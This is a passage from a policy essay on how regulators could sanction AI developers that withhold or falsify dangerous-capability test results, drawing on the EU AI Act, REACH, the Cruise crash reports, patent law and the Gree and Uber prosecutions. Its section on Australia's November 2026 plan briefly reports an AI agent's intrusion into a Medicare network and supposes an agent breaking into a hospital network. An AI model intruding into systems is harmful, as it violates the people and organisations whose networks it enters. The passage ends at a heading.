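The AI Act does not appear to let the Commission presume from missing results that a model is dangerous. The Act's presumption about computing power is based on a known fact, and it determines only whether a model belongs to the systemic-risk class, not whether the model crosses a danger threshold.

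The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which the Commission is applying in the Temu case, lets the Commission decide on the facts available if a company withholds information. The result may be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated. EU lawmakers included no equivalent in the AI Act, adopted two years later, and a court would probably be reluctant to read one into it.

The Commission has a slower route to the same safeguards. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024). The European Commission's regulation of July 2026 allows the office to demand access to the model's weights and source code, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The office may also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. If the evaluation raises a "serious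 and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. A developer's silence can therefore lead to a test, but the Commission cannot use this power to demand filters until the test has been done.

Article 93 also provides for a structured dialogue, in which a developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The example developer could promise to keep strict filters until its repeat study was finished. This commitment would achieve nearly everything the presumption would, but it requires the developer's agreement.

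The Commission may order interim measures if an infringement appears likely at first sight (a *prima facie* finding) and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage. An unanswered formal request could probably support the *prima facie* finding, but the regulation does not specify whether a missing result can count as evidence of the risk. An overdue biological test from a developer whose earlier model had come close to the threshold would make a better case than an unanswered request alone.

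The Code of Practice does not appear to contain the presumption either. Its safety margin for weak testing is based on a similar idea, but the margin applies to test results that exist.

Developers can adopt the rule themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to its model Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A developer could promise in its framework to treat any model with an overdue biological test the same way. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such presumption, but the promise would be enforceable under both. If the example developer had made this promise and then released its model without the stricter safeguards, California's attorney general could sue it for breaking the promise without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

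## Suspending or withdrawing permission to operate

An authority that lacks information about a product can also stop its sale. If a company delays a report to keep selling, stopping sales removes the reason for the delay, and officials don't have to work out how large a fine would have the same effect.

An authority can intervene in three ways. An entry bar keeps a product off the market until the company supplies the required information. A suspension halts an activity already under way, usually until the company meets certain conditions. A revocation cancels a permission the company obtained with incomplete or false information.

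A company gains less by delaying when the authority acts earlier. The example developer was assumed earlier to make €10 million a day in profit from its new model. Under an entry bar, it would have earned nothing from the model before 14 May. If the AI Office had suspended sales on 4 April, 20 days after launch, the developer would have kept €200 million. If officials had acted only when the result arrived, it would have kept €600 million.

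### "No data, no market"

Article 5 of REACH (2006), the EU's main chemicals law, is titled *No data, no market*. It forbids companies to make a substance in the EU or put it on the market there until they have registered it, where REACH requires registration. Registration is generally required from one tonne a year. To register, a company sends the European Chemicals Agency a file on the substance's properties and hazards, with more data for larger quantities.

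A company that obeys the rule loses sales each day its file is missing, even if no official notices. Inspectors still have to catch companies that sell unregistered chemicals, but the launch of a frontier model is much easier to notice than the sale of a chemical.

REACH also protects companies from official delays. A company may generally start production or import three weeks after it submits its file, unless the agency objects. Without a similar limit, a 30-day backlog at the AI Office would cost the developer of a harmless model €300 million.

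The agency first checks only whether the file is complete. It examines data quality later, and only for some files. A similar check by the AI Office would catch only the gaps that officials can see, as would a presumption of danger.

An entry bar could make lying more attractive. If a false report has a 5% chance of leading to a fine, as assumed earlier, the expected penalty is at most €30 million, or three days' profit. A company that must otherwise stay off the market for 60 days has a strong reason to file a false report, so an entry bar needs a separate and serious sanction for false information.

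### Revoking a merger approval

Companies planning a large merger in the EU need the Commission's approval first. The Commission can revoke its approval if it relied on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible, or if a company obtained the approval by deceit. It can then decide the case again without the usual time limits.

Sanofi and Synthélabo, two French drug makers, notified the European Commission of their merger on 12 February 1999 and received approval on 15 March, according to the Commission's *SANOFI / SYNTHELABO* (1999). Five complaints followed about morphine and related narcotic ingredients. When the Commission asked, the companies confirmed that they had failed to mention their joint monopoly on narcotic ingredients, according to the law firm CMS. The Commission revoked the approval and later restored it on condition that the companies sell some of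 Synthélabo's operations, according to BioCentury's *Sanofi, European Commission drug discovery news* (1999).

The European Commission (1999) also fined the companies for the omission, holding that low sales in a market did not justify leaving it out of the notification. But the law then capped such a fine at €50,000, very little for a drug company. Revocation gave the Commission a second chance to protect competition, which a fine could not have done.

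Withdrawing permission makes the most sense when the missing fact would have changed the decision. The European Commission left Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in place despite the false statements about matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts, because it had already considered what would happen if Facebook could match them. Undoing a merger also becomes harder once the companies have combined their staff and factories.

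The AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release, so the Commission has no approval to revoke if a Model Report turns out to be false. The nearest equivalent is its power to reopen a case it closed on the basis of false or incomplete information.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), developed AI software for driving cars and ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. It also had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

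At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

Another driver had caused the first impact, but the dragging was the software's own error. Cruise left it out of several accounts to regulators.

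According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), a Cruise employee told the commission by telephone on 3 October that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted remote assistance. The commission asked for video on 5 October and received the full recording on 19 October. It counted 15 days of withholding, from 3 to 18 October, and also accused Cruise of misleading the DMV with a video that did not cover the whole incident.

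Cruise employees tried to show NHTSA the full video in a call on 3 October, but the part with the dragging did not play, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The employees sent the agency a copy that day. Cruise's written report, filed the same day, omitted the dragging, although the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A second report on 11 October also omitted it. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to the agency on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

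Handing over the video did not excuse the incomplete reports. A developer would have a similar problem if it sent the AI Office raw test logs but left the bad score out of its Model Report. Officials might never find the score in the logs, and the developer would have given them a summary that implied there was no such score.

### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four rules, one on misrepresenting information about the technology's safety and three on danger to the public. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department to get the permits back. It could still test cars with a safety driver. Cruise also lost its authority from the state commission to carry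 passengers in driverless cars, because that authority depended on the DMV permit.

On the same day, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The state commission called this misleading and added it to the allegations against the company.

Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled all 950 vehicles for a software update, according to Newsday. It also lost its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024), long before the financial penalties came.

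| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits, with no end date |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting, which the agency could extend by a year |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution for providing a false record |

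The state commission fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days, or $112,500 in total. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge asked it to explain why it should not pay $112,500 or some other amount. Claims Journal (2024) described the fine as the maximum allowed. It was the maximum under the provision the commission used, which allows a fine as an alternative to suspending or revoking a permit. The commission's earlier ruling also cited a provision for fines of up to $100,000 per offence, with each further day counted as a new offence, which could have come to $1.5 million over 15 days.

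### Comparing the suspension with the fines

The three financial penalties total $2,112,500. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured pedestrian $8 million (SFist, 2024), but that payment settled her claim and was not a penalty for withholding information.

The suspension cost far more than the penalties, though the exact amount is unknown. In its annual results, GM (2025) recorded restructuring charges for Cruise of $478 million in 2023 and about $1.1 billion in 2024. Together these are about 750 times the penalties, but they also cover the indefinite delay of a new vehicle and GM's later decision to leave the business. The 2023 charges alone, which predate that decision, are about 226 times the penalties. Even if the suspension caused only a tenth of the 2023 charges, that tenth would be more than 20 times the penalties.

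Lost sales were a small part of the harm to Cruise, whose revenue in 2023 was only $102 million. Its adjusted operating loss fell from $2.7 billion that year to $1.7 billion in 2024. A suspension can save a loss-making company money in the short run because it no longer has to run the service. Cruise mainly lost time, while its competitors kept their cars on the road. GM had once planned for $1 billion in annual revenue from Cruise by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

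In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension presumably made both problems worse, but GM might have left anyway.

It is also unclear how much of the suspension was a response to the withheld information. KQED reported that the DMV acted both because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had not disclosed the full details. The DMV might have suspended the permits over the dragging alone, even if Cruise had described it on the first day. The billion-dollar charges are therefore a poor estimate of what the concealment cost. The difference in speed is easier to measure, since the DMV acted in about three weeks and the fines took eight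 to thirteen months.

### Inequitable conduct in patent law

Taking away a valuable right for withholding information can also do harm, as it has in American patent law. Applicants must tell the US patent office about information they know to be material to whether their invention deserves a patent, such as an earlier article describing the same idea. If an applicant deliberately withheld such information, a court could hold the whole patent unenforceable for "inequitable conduct", even if only one of its many claims was affected. The owner then could not stop anyone from using the invention. The finding could also make related patents unenforceable.

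Courts had come to accept fairly weak evidence. Some balanced the two elements against each other, so a very important omission could make up for thin evidence of intent. Accused infringers therefore had a strong incentive to search the applicant's files for information that had not been disclosed. By one estimate from the 1980s, 80% of patent infringement cases included an allegation of inequitable conduct.

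The rule was meant to inform examiners, but it led applicants to protect themselves by sending the patent office far too many documents. An examiner who gets hundreds of documents, with no indication of which ones matter, may miss the important one.

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, narrowed the rule in 2011 in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson*. The patent covered disposable blood sugar test strips. Its owner, Abbott, had told the American patent office that an earlier patent required a protective membrane, which the new strip lacked. Abbott had described the earlier patent differently to the European Patent Office and did not disclose those statements to the American examiner.

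After *Therasense*, a challenger must prove by clear and convincing evidence that:

- the patent office would not have allowed the claim if it had known the missing information;
- the applicant knew of the information, knew it was material, and deliberately decided to withhold it.

Intent to deceive must also be the most reasonable explanation of the evidence, so even gross negligence is no longer enough. The court made one exception to the first requirement, which is that seriously dishonest acts, such as filing an unmistakably false sworn statement, count as material whatever their effect on the patent.

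Four judges objected that the new test came close to abolishing the doctrine. But when the case returned to the trial court in 2012, the judge applied the stricter test and again found Abbott's patent unenforceable.

If an AI law threatened a developer with losing its whole market over any missing result, developers would send the AI Office every log they had, and competitors would search one another's reports for gaps. Under a standard like the one in *Therasense*, the company with honest doubts would keep its right to sell despite filing late, while the company that removed a test from its log would probably fall under the exception for serious dishonesty. But that standard is too strict for temporary precautions, since officials often cannot tell whether a result would have mattered until they see it.

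### What Article 93 allows

The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a general-purpose model after release. Under Article 93, in the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission may ask a provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative by foreign providers;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
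- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Withdrawal generally means that the provider stops supplying a product, while recall also covers products that people already have. The Act defines both terms only for AI systems, and its definition of recall includes disabling a system or taking it out of service. The Commission would presumably apply similar meanings to models.

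Article 93 requires a serious and substantiated concern only for requests to reduce risks. Read literally, it lets the Commission ask for a recall on less evidence than it needs to ask for a risk-reducing measure such as a filter. EU courts are unlikely to accept that without qualification, because the Commission must act proportionately. It would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough, and a judge would probably ask why it had not first demanded the information under Article 91. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure, but it does not have to.

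A missing report alone would be weak grounds for a recall. The first item on the list is a better fit, because it lets the Commission ask the provider to complete its documentation. As with interim measures, the case for a restriction would be stronger if the developer's previous model had come close to the danger threshold.

Under Article 93, the Commission cannot switch off a model itself. If a provider refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, but the example developer would earn back the maximum fine in 60 days of further sales. A large developer would probably still comply, because open defiance would damage its standing with customers and regulators. Cruise's regulators had more direct power because driving without a permit was illegal.

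### Injunctions under state law

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. California's SB 53 sets civil penalties for developers but does not expressly let the attorney general seek an injunction to enforce its disclosure duties. The vetoed SB 1047 expressly granted that power, which suggests that the legislature knew how to include it if it wanted to.

The attorney general may also be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business practices that break other laws. A developer would argue that the remedy in SB 53 is the only one available. If the court rejected that argument, it would most likely order the company to publish the missing summary, because an order to stop selling the model would go much further than the duty the company broke.

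The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed allowed injunctions and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment replaced much of that text. The state's attorney general can also use an older law, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, to seek an order against repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business. That law counts conduct as "repeated" if it affects more than one person, so it might cover a developer that withheld a single summary from the public.

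Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a developer to get its risk findings approved by officials before releasing a model. State officials therefore cannot halt a model on their own authority, the way the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, and would have to persuade a judge first.

### Restricting the example developer's model

Suppose the AI Office notices on 16 March 2027 that the example developer's Model Report is missing. It could ask for the report by 20 March and then restrict the model in stages:

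1. The developer takes no new customers.
2. It blocks most biology questions and vets its users, at a cost of €3 million a day, as in the earlier example of presuming danger until results arrive.
3. It stops selling the model, at a cost of €10 million a day.

The first two stages would pressure the developer without cutting off existing customers. The third would remove all profit from further delay, but officials should reserve it for a developer that still refuses to answer, or for a danger that filters cannot contain. Each stage would end once the developer supplied complete results, unless the results justified keeping it in place.

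After 14 May the AI Office has the result, so a suspension can no longer pressure the developer to disclose it. Officials could still restrict the model if it is dangerous, but they should not keep a safe model off the market just to punish a late report, because a fine can punish the developer without hurting anyone else.

The main reason for caution is the harm a suspension would do to customers. Cruise's passengers could take another taxi, but a hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records may need weeks to test a replacement. If 5,000 businesses each lost €10,000 a day while they switched, their combined loss of €50 million a day would be five times the developer's own. Officials may hesitate to impose such losses on people who did nothing wrong, and a developer that knows this has less reason to fear suspension. The threat could therefore deter small developers more than the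 large ones on which thousands of businesses depend.

The authority can reduce the harm by restricting only one model. The example developer could move its customers back to its previous model if that model's Model Report was complete. The DMV similarly restricted only part of Cruise's operations, letting it continue testing with a safety driver. Customers could also get a few weeks' notice when the risk allows it, and developers could promise in their contracts to keep an older version available.

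A suspension is harder to enforce once a model's weights have been published. If the example developer runs its model on its own servers, it can block access within minutes. If it has published the weights, it can stop offering the download and ask other websites to remove their copies, but it cannot delete copies on private computers. If people have downloaded 100,000 copies and delete 99% of them, 1,000 remain, and anyone who holds one can share it again or remove the model's safeguards.

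When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, only a ban on release until the test result arrives would keep a dangerous ability out of circulation while officials wait. The AI Office could refuse such developers the Code's 15 extra business days for a full Model Report, if the Code gives it that discretion. Otherwise, the weights would already be public when the result arrived, and suspending permission would be of no use.

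## Criminal charges and personal liability

The company bears the fines and suspensions, but an individual decides whether to send the report. Suppose the manager in charge of the example developer's launch will get a €2 million bonus for keeping to the schedule and owns 0.01% of the company's shares. If the Commission imposed the maximum fine of €600 million, the manager would lose about €60,000 as a shareholder. If the chance of that fine is one in four, the expected loss is €15,000, less than 1% of the bonus. Even if the fine were ten times as large, the expected loss would be less than a tenth of the bonus.

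The company could take back the bonus, but it probably won't if its directors wanted the delay. Personal liability penalizes whoever made the decision. Employers can often reimburse a fine, but they can't take an employee's place in prison. The threat of prison also helps a junior compliance officer, who can tell an impatient superior that she won't risk jail for a launch date. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough" (the Guardian, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

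Individuals are harder to prosecute than companies because prosecutors normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the person knew. At a large developer, a tester may know a model's test score, a lawyer may know the disclosure deadline, and an executive may know the launch date, but perhaps nobody knows all three.

### Failing to report, lying and concealing

To prove the offence of failing to report, prosecutors have to show that the law required a report, that the deadline passed without one and, under most such laws, that the person knew the relevant facts.

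Someone with no duty to speak can still commit the offence of *making a false statement to an authority* if they volunteer information they know is false. A report that omits a crucial fact may also qualify. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise, for example, over a crash report that did not mention that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

*Concealing or obstructing* usually requires an active step to keep information from an authority, such as deleting a log or paying a witness to keep quiet. Prosecutors generally also have to prove that the person intended to hinder a current or expected inquiry.

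None of the AI disclosure laws in the EU, California or New York appears to make a late safety report a crime. Prosecutors would have to rely on general criminal law, which covers lies and concealment much better than a failure to report. US federal law allows up to five years in prison for knowingly making a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction, but developers send their SB 53 reports to a state office, so that law may not apply. California makes it a felony to file a false "instrument" in a public office, though a court would have to decide whether a risk summary counts as an instrument.

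### The Gree executives

Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, failing to report a hazardous product defect can be a crime. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission "immediately" if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission's rules generally interpret "immediately" as within 24 hours. A director or employee who "knowingly and willfully" breaks this duty faces up to five years in prison.

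Charley Loh and Simon Chu were the chief executive and chief administrative officer of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers from the Chinese manufacturer Gree. Some of the dehumidifiers overheated and caught fire. Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy, wire fraud and failing to report. To prove knowledge, prosecutors relied on customers' complaints of fires and on test results that showed the defect. They argued that the two men knew they had to report at once but stayed silent for at least six months.

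In November 2023 a jury in Los Angeles convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the commission, but acquitted them of wire fraud. They were the first individuals convicted under the act for failing to report. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38.

The Gree companies paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016 and agreed in 2021 to criminal penalties of $91 million. Those penalties cost the companies' owners money but sent no one to prison. A manager who thinks mainly about this year's launch might still discount the prison sentences heavily, because they came nearly twelve years after Gree recalled the dehumidifiers in 2013.

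The case is a fairly close model for the version of the example in which the developer delays to protect its launch. A similar AI law could apply before anyone is injured, since the American duty begins when a defect *could* cause serious harm.

### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, went to trial for covering up a data breach. The FTC was already investigating Uber's security after a breach in 2014, and Sullivan testified to the agency on 4 November 2016. Ten days later he learned that hackers had stolen data on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

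Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC. After Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan gave him a misleading summary of the incident. Uber disclosed the breach that November and fired Sullivan.

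In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing that someone else has committed a serious crime and taking an active step to conceal it. The timing of his testimony, the false sentence in the agreements and the altered account for his new boss helped to show that he knew what he was hiding and from whom.

Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. In May 2023 the judge imposed three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, but warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect prison. Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal, and that the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury on obstruction. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected his arguments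 in March 2025 and upheld both convictions.

Many security professionals thought the prosecution had singled out one employee for a decision that others at Uber knew about. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, and gave immunity to a company lawyer who had worked on the response. An AI law with personal liability could likewise lead to charges against only a subordinate if the people with the most authority left the least evidence of their involvement. Still, the jury had good evidence of deception. A security chief who had told the FTC about the breach and then lost an argument over when to tell customers would have had a much stronger defense.

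### Named managers in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act makes it easier to identify a responsible individual, because Ofcom can require a company that receives an information request to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance. If the company then commits the offence of not complying, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it also commits an offence.

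Similar offences apply if the company knowingly or recklessly gives false information, encrypts its answer so that Ofcom cannot understand it, or destroys or alters documents that Ofcom has requested. The more serious ones carry up to two years in prison. A company has a defence to the basic offence if it could not reasonably have complied on time and has since taken all reasonable steps to do so. A manager can also avoid liability by showing that he had been in the job too briefly to do anything, or did not know the company had named him.

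Prosecutors under this law need to show only that the manager did not do enough to stop the breach, not that he ordered it. An executive who avoided asking about test results would therefore get little protection from his ignorance. But the rule depends on the company naming someone, and 4chan, which ignored Ofcom's requests altogether, presumably named nobody. The offences also require a request, so they would not cover a developer's failure to send a Model Report that was due without one.

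### Australia's plan of November 2026

Australia is considering criminal penalties specifically for AI companies. On 10 November 2026, after OpenAI gave late notice of the Medicare breach, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies and accepted all of them. Several only ask officials to "consider" or "explore" something, so accepting them does not commit the government to creating a new criminal offence.

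The firmer promises are in a separate announcement that day. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, quickly notify the government of incidents, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the government is already writing the legislation, which will set up a new regulator. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

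| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Safety duties for frontier AI companies | Announced; bill planned for 2027 |
| AI safety regulator with "significant penalties" | Announced; size of penalties open |
| Duty to notify incidents "rapidly" | Announced; "incident" and "rapidly" undefined |
| Fixed deadlines for safety reports | Under consideration |
| Protection for companies that report in time | Under consideration |
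| Criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" | Under consideration |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Under consideration |
| Liability of directors and senior officers | Open |

The "failure to prevent" offence would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age. Australia has had a comparable offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery since 2024. A company can defend itself against that charge by showing it had adequate procedures.

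The two criminal options would cover different parts of a case like the Medicare breach. A "failure to prevent" charge would cover the agent's intrusion in June. Only the regulatory non-compliance option would cover the company's silence until September, and only if a law had required it to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that such reporting was at their own discretion, and both said they would welcome a legal duty, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

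The review describes the "failure to prevent" offence as applying to companies. Unless Parliament extended the offence to individuals, a conviction would lead to another corporate fine, with the same weak effect on the manager with the €2 million bonus.

Nobody seems likely to face charges over the Medicare breach itself. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the breach.

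The review also suggests protecting developers that report incidents and near misses, on the model of Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how authorities can use what a company tells them. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended such protection for information that companies volunteer. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report extends the recommendation to information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found.

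The value of this protection depends on what counts as independent. Suppose a developer reports that one of its agents broke into a hospital's network. If the regulator may demand the agent's logs the next day and fine the company based on them, the protection is worth little. If the regulator may not use anything the report leads to, a careless company could make itself almost immune by reporting quickly and in detail. The rule also needs an exception for lateness, because the date of a report is usually the best proof that it was late.

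Information Age expected more details of the national standards by the end of 2026. On 2 December, Piper Alderman still described the standards as proposed. The committee's 46 recommendations do not change the law by themselves.

### Self-incrimination

A duty to report can force someone to supply evidence against themselves. Many legal systems recognise a privilege against self-incrimination, which bars the state from compelling suspects to help prove their own guilt. This privilege protects companies much less than it protects people.

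In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission suspected a chemicals company of taking part in a cartel. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could compel the company to answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if these helped to prove an infringement. The Commission could not compel answers that amounted to admitting the infringement, because it had to prove the infringement itself.

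The same distinction would probably apply to requests under the AI Act. The AI Office could ask the example developer for the results of every biological test and the date on which each manager saw them. It probably could not require the company to confirm that it had withheld the report to avoid supervision. The company would therefore have to supply most of the evidence about what its managers knew, but officials would have to infer the motive themselves.

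Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, relied on the privilege against self-incrimination. British inspectors had questioned him about an illegal scheme to support Guinness's share price during a takeover, and he could have gone to prison for refusing to answer. Prosecutors then used the transcripts at his criminal trial. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this made the trial unfair. The court added that the privilege does not generally extend to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents that police seize under a warrant.

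If officials forced a manager at the example developer to explain the delay under threat of punishment, prosecutors in Europe could not normally use that explanation to convict the manager. They could still use the test log from 1 March if they obtained it lawfully, because it existed before anyone asked for it.

American corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a company cannot invoke it to withhold records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that an employee who keeps the company's records cannot refuse to produce them either, even if the records incriminate that employee. Prosecutors may not tell the jury that the employee produced them, and the employee may still refuse to testify about his or her own conduct.

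The Commission says that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this assurance with the treatment of data-breach notices under the GDPR, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but considers it uncertain whether the principle will hold in practice. The assurance is narrower than Australia's proposed protection because officials could still use the report's contents as evidence.

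Those contents can be damaging, because the Commission's template asks for the chain of events that led to the incident and a root cause analysis, including any failure or circumvention of the safeguards. A provider can leave the root cause analysis out of its initial report, so fear of what it might reveal is a poor reason to miss the initial deadline. Germany's data protection act gives breach notices firmer protection. Authorities may use a notice in penalty proceedings against the company that filed it only if the company consents.

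### The four versions of the example

The table assumes a criminal law that contains all three offences and requires prosecutors to prove knowledge. It covers only the people who made the decisions, because a company's guilt also depends on rules about whose knowledge counts as the company's.

| Version | Failing to report | False statement | Concealing or obstructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest doubt | Unlikely | No | No |
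| Delay to protect the launch | Likely | Only if someone gives a false excuse | Unlikely from silence alone |
| Only the favourable runs | Likely, for the two missing runs | Likely, if the law covers half-truths | Possible, if someone hid the other runs |
| Concealment | Likely | Yes | Likely, if the manager expected an inquiry |

The American act requires wilfulness as well as knowledge, and wilfulness roughly means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The managers with honest doubts knew about the score and the deadline, but they thought they had nothing reliable to file, and the repeat study they ordered supports this. A negligent mistake of this kind should lead at most to a fine.

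If the AI Office asked on 20 March why the report was missing, and one of the managers who had delayed it to protect the launch falsely answered that testing was unfinished, that manager could commit a further offence. A legal system that punished only false statements could not charge the managers with anything before that lie, which is the main argument for also making it a crime to knowingly fail to report.

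In the concealment version, the manager who removed the 1 March run from the log is the obvious defendant. The executive who signed the false report may have believed the log, in which case he did not lie. A British-style offence could still apply to him if the AI Office had asked for the results and he had taken no reasonable steps to check the answer. Holding him liable would be unfair if he had checked carefully and a subordinate had deceived him.

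### Whether staff will write less down

Prosecutors prove knowledge mostly from documents, so people who fear prosecution have a reason to write less down. A cautious manager might discuss a delay by telephone rather than email. If a manager delays reporting a result, an email saying "the graders may have made errors" supports the claim that he honestly doubted it, while "let's call it preliminary until the contracts are signed" suggests that he delayed deliberately and could help to convict him.

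The engineer who found the bad score has a different incentive. A dated message to the manager shows that the engineer passed the warning on, so personal liability may lead junior staff to write more. The message also proves that the manager knew, so he might tell staff to raise concerns only in meetings or with the company's lawyers. Sending a score to a lawyer does not make the score secret, at least in the United States, where attorney-client privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts.

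Losing these records would hurt safety as well as prosecutions. An engineer who joins the team in June needs to know that a model crossed a threshold in March, how the testers got it to show the ability, and why somebody doubted the result. No one knows how often fear of prosecution would keep AI developers from recording such things. The Gree and Uber cases don't answer that question, because people in both cases left plenty of documents behind.

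Lawmakers can reduce the risk by limiting criminal liability to people who knowingly withhold information, lie or destroy records. If an honest misjudgement of a score could lead to prison, anyone who wrote a frank note about uncertainty would be taking a legal risk. Record-keeping duties also help. Signatories of the Code must document serious incidents and keep the documentation for at least five years. A similar duty could require an automatic log of every dangerous-capability evaluation. A manager can legally avoid writing an incriminating email, but he could hide a logged evaluation only by tampering with the log or lying about it.

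## Choosing among the sanctions, and the legal limits on them

An authority with all these sanctions would still have to choose among them. If it always used the harshest, it would treat a company that doubted its graders the same as one that deleted a test, and a court would probably cancel some of the penalties. In the United States, a court or Congress could also remove a disclosure duty, along with the sanctions for breaking it.

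### Proportionality

A proportionate sanction is no harsher than the breach and the aim justify. An authority dealing with a late or missing test result can ask four questions:

- How serious was the breach?
- Was the company careful, negligent or dishonest?
- What harm did the delay cause?
- Would a milder measure work as well?

Harm is the hardest factor to assess. If the AI Office would have left the example developer's model on sale, the 60-day delay changed little. If it would have demanded filters, the delay exposed the public to a risk that officials could have reduced, even if nobody misused the model. Suppose there was a 1-in-1,000 chance during those 60 days of an attack causing €100 billion in damage. The expected harm was then €100 million, which an authority can reasonably count even though no attack took place.

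The US Supreme Court considered a pure failure to disclose in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, as travellers must when they carry more than $10,000. The money was lawful, and he meant to repay a debt with it. The government wanted to keep all of it, but the Court held by five votes to four that this would be grossly disproportionate, partly because his silence had deprived the government only of information. An AI developer that withheld a biological-risk score could argue the same, but less convincingly, because officials need the score to protect people.

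The fourth question matters most for suspensions. If the AI Office could get the score the next day by sending an email, officials could hardly justify stopping sales to get it.

### Starting with persuasion

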